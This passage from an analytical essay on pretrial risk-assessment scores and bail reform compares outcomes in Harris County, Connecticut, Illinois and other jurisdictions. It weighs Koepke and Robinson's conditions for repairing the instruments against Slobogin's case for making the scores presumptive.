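Everyone released would also get practical help, such as reminders, transport, childcare at the courthouse and an easy way to change a court date. The hearings are designed to take a lot of time and work, so that prosecutors will rarely ask for detention.

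The 34-year-old man in the theft example faces a felony charge, so a rule limited to misdemeanours wouldn't release him automatically. He would have a release hearing, where his lawyer could explain why he missed court fourteen months ago. If theft were not on the list of serious charges, no prosecutor could ask to detain him, whatever his record.

Such rules rely on the charge, which is a crude guide to what someone will do. They would release a man with six missed court dates and a misdemeanour charge, and expose a woman with no record to detention over a single accusation of robbery. They would also give more power to the officer who writes down the charge, and in San Francisco the charge already altered about a quarter of the PSA's recommendations. Robinson and Koepke admit that their measures could have unintended results, but argue that these rules at least require release in more cases,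 whereas a score does not bind the judge.

### How reforms without scores have fared

Harris County, Texas, has tried automatic release for misdemeanours since its 2019 settlement, and the share of people jailed before trial on those charges has fallen from 60% to 10%. A court upheld the policy in October 2026, according to *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026).

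Connecticut's results look much worse. In 2017 its legislators ended cash bail for most misdemeanours, with exceptions for domestic violence and for defendants whom a judge considers a flight risk or a threat. In *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, Whiting (2026) reports figures from Vera Institute of Justice researchers who studied what followed. The state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026.

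These figures are numbers of people, not the rates mentioned in the headline. They fell by around 12% over the decade, but nearly all of that drop came before 2019. By comparison, from 2019 to 2025 the pretrial population of Massachusetts fell by 16% and the whole jail population of Pennsylvania fell by 25%.

The Vera researchers blame high bail and long stays. Connecticut's median bail is $50,000, compared with $5,000 in other places they studied, and the median stay is 42 days, compared with 16 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The law left most felony bail unchanged. Class D felonies, which the researchers treat as lower-level, accounted for 21% of the people held in 2024 and 2025.

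The number of people in jail for missing court dates also rose, from 180 on an average day in 2019 to 311 in 2026. (Whiting calls these daily bookings, but also says police booked only about 2,000 such people in 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably count people held.) A rule that releases people without helping them get to court may only delay their time in jail.

The Harris County and Connecticut figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups. Harris County's figure covers only people arrested for misdemeanours, the group whose treatment changed, while Connecticut's covers everyone awaiting trial. Reforming misdemeanour bail can't much reduce the population of a jail full of people charged with felonies. Reformers who want large reductions have to include some felonies, and the argument about danger is difficult in those cases.

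New York did include many felonies, and detention there fell sharply, though reoffending rose among high-risk people. Illinois went furthest, abolishing cash bail in September 2023 and allowing detention only after a prosecutor's petition and a hearing. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found smaller jail populations after the first year and no rise in missed court dates. Illinois isn't a pure test of release without scores, however, because judges may still consult a score, although the law forbids them to detain someone based on a score alone.

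### What would repair require?

Koepke and Robinson would prefer courts to do without the instruments, but they also set minimum conditions for courts that keep them:

- The forecasts rest on recent local data, from after the county's own reforms.
- Officials keep comparing the forecasts with what happens, and publish the results.
- The instrument forecasts violence separately from other arrests and missed court dates.
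- The formula, the data behind it and the cut-offs are public, and the report gives the chance of success instead of the chance of failure.
- A community board with its own staff and money helps to oversee the instrument. Its members include people who have faced charges and survivors of violence as well as judges and lawyers.
- No score leads to a recommendation to detain. At most it leads to a hearing.

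Koepke and Robinson have acted on this fallback position. In *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), their organisation Upturn and six allies asked for stricter rules on how SB 10's instruments would operate, less than five months after the coalition had said that courts shouldn't use any.

The open letter recommends much the same: courts should show defendants their scores and let them contest errors, test an instrument on local people and adjust it, and check regularly for racial bias. The two sides differ mainly on who should be in control. The letter does not propose a community board, and it treats a repaired instrument as an improvement on judges, while Koepke and Robinson treat it as something to tolerate.

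Some repair has already happened. In June 2021 the PSA's funder and its publisher advised courts to remove recommendations of detention and of money bail from their grids, to stop raising recommendations because of the charge, and to avoid printing high scores in red or orange. The new advice supports Koepke and Robinson's complaint about how courts had been using the scores. In the Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 survey, 73% of counties with an instrument said they used it to decide whether to release or detain. But courts don't have to follow the advice, and New Jersey's 2024 grid still lists "No Release Recommended" for the highest scores and raises recommendations for certain charges.

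The conditions are also hard to meet together. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people a year and police rearrest 2% of them for violence. That is 20 people, spread over six scores. If 50 people have the highest score and their true rate is 5%, the county should expect two or three of them to be rearrested for violence, but in any one year it could easily see none or five, which would make the observed rate 0% or 10%. Combining five years of cases would give a steadier figure, but the oldest cases might predate the latest reform. Adding cases from other counties would also help, but the data would no longer be local.

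So a large city could satisfy Koepke and Robinson for missed court dates and rearrest, while a rural county probably couldn't. Even a large city may struggle to do so for violence. Multnomah County responded to this problem by hiding the PSA's violence flag from its judges, which seems more honest than showing them a prediction that nobody can check.

### Should a score bind the judge?

Slobogin argues in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the scores have accomplished little because judges can ignore them. Slobogin thinks abolishing pretrial detention is politically hopeless in a country that fears crime, but that a rule normally allowing courts to detain only people with high scores could free most detainees and still reassure the public. In Cook County, Illinois, only 7% of people were scored as high risk for missing court and 8% as high risk for violence.

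Slobogin would let judges depart from the score only on very strong evidence. His examples are a man who has threatened to kill his wife, and a man who missed court before but has since got a job and a car. An instrument would qualify for this role only if its developers trained it on local data and retested it periodically, and if it ranked people well and gave accurate failure rates.

Critics say this would judge defendants by a profile instead of as individuals. Slobogin replies that personal stories don't reliably help defendants. A judge may hear about a deprived childhood and conclude that the defendant is more dangerous, or may be more sympathetic to stories from people of the judge's own class. Bail judges also almost never write down their reasons, which makes those reasons harder to challenge than an instrument's nine listed inputs.

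Slobogin's most striking evidence comes from the first six months of the PSA in San Francisco, with 2,298 people arrested:

| | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |

Judges detained more Black than white defendants. If they had followed the PSA, they would have detained far fewer people in every group, and fewer Black than white defendants. If these figures are right, letting judges override the score added to the racial gap, as it may have in Kentucky.

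Slobogin's figures need some care, however. Slobogin also reports that the release rate in San Francisco rose to 61%, but if judges detained more than half of each group, the two figures can't describe the same stage. The 61% may include later releases. Other researchers found that the same failure-to-appear score meant different things for different racial groups in San Francisco, so the instrument might not have met Slobogin's conditions.

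Kentucky is weaker evidence than Slobogin suggests. Its 2011 law came two years before the state adopted the PSA. Slobogin writes that releases initially rose without an apparent increase in crime, but Stevenson found that missed court dates and new crimes both increased.

A binding rule also makes the zombie objection more serious. When a score is only advice, a judge can discount it if she knows the county has started texting court reminders. Under Slobogin's rule, she would need extraordinary evidence about the individual to depart from the score. A reminder that everyone gets wouldn't qualify, so she would have to base the decision on an outdated failure rate.

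To decide how much risk justifies jail, Slobogin compares detention with arrest, which requires probable cause. Judges in one survey put probable cause at about 45% certainty on average, and Slobogin thinks long detention should require something close to that. The public may be stricter, since people in another survey would not allow detention below a 60% chance of reoffending.

Under this standard, the theft defendant could be detained if he had another charge pending, which would raise his PSA rearrest score to 5. In the development data, 48% of people with that score had a new arrest. Under New Jersey's grid, the same man would be released with a call and a meeting every other week. In Kentucky, only 26% of people with the highest score had a new arrest, so no rearrest score could justify detention there. A New Mexico study that Slobogin cites found that 71% of detentions would be false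 positives if courts held only people with a score of 6. If that means that 29% would have been rearrested, New Mexico's scores don't meet the standard either.

The standard rules out detention for risk of violence almost everywhere, because even people with the violence flag rarely have more than a one-in-ten chance of a violent arrest. So Slobogin would have to accept a much lower threshold for violent crime, detain people based on their risk of arrest for any offense, including shoplifting, or leave dangerous cases to hearings about specific threats. Courts that chose the hearings would come close to what Robinson and Koepke want.

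### The position in late 2026

States treat the scores differently. New Jersey requires them by law and uses the PSA statewide, and Kentucky made a score part of the bail decision in 2011. Illinois permits them within limits, and California has left the choice to its counties. New York doesn't let judges directly consider dangerousness, so courts there shouldn't use a score that predicts rearrest. New York City's instrument predicts only whether people will come to court.

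National totals for the instruments' use are not very reliable. The Bail Project says that at least 60 jurisdictions, home to about 25% of Americans, use an instrument, but it gives no date, and the 25% matches an estimate from around 2018. Slobogin quotes a 2023 count that found the PSA in use in at least four states and many large cities. Some places have moved towards the instruments since the Pretrial Justice Institute stopped supporting them. Multnomah County adopted the PSA in 2023, and in February 2026 a Virginia Senate subcommittee backed a bill to recognise it.

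Federal policy has turned against cashless bail. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes threatening public safety, and told agencies to identify federal money they could withhold from those places. The order applies whether or not a place uses risk scores, so a state that replaced money bail with the PSA is as exposed as one that replaced it with rules about charges. A county could keep its instrument and avoid the threat by bringing back money bail, but neither supporters nor critics of the scores want that.

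The main instruments are still fixed formulas. Researchers have tried machine learning and a language model on past bail cases, but the judges in those cases did not use them. A court using a language model would struggle to meet Koepke and Robinson's condition that outsiders can see every factor and its weight.

### Predictions that courts can now check

Robinson and Koepke cautioned in 2019 that the evidence did not "clearly establish the impacts of these instruments". Much of the dispute took place before the Dane County trial had reported and before anyone could see how New Jersey's reform had turned out after several years, but people on both sides still committed themselves to predictions.

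A county that refused the PSA because it expected wider racial gaps, or forecasts that always overstated risk, can now compare those fears with results from places that adopted it. A county that bought training and software because supporters promised fewer people in jail with no more crime can check that promise against the results too. If its jail population hasn't fallen, it has reason to ask what purpose the score serves, even if the AUC is high.

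Counties could also test the remedies. A county that uses the PSA could withdraw it from half of its judges, chosen at random, and require the rest to follow it unless they give written reasons. Randomly assigning judges rather than individual cases would avoid the problem that Raji and Liu found in Dane County, though it would take many judges, probably from several counties. If the judges without scores detained no more people than the others and saw no more missed court dates or arrests, the county could stop paying for the instrument. If the judges required to follow the PSA safely released many more people, Slobogin would have the evidence that Kentucky's results did not provide.
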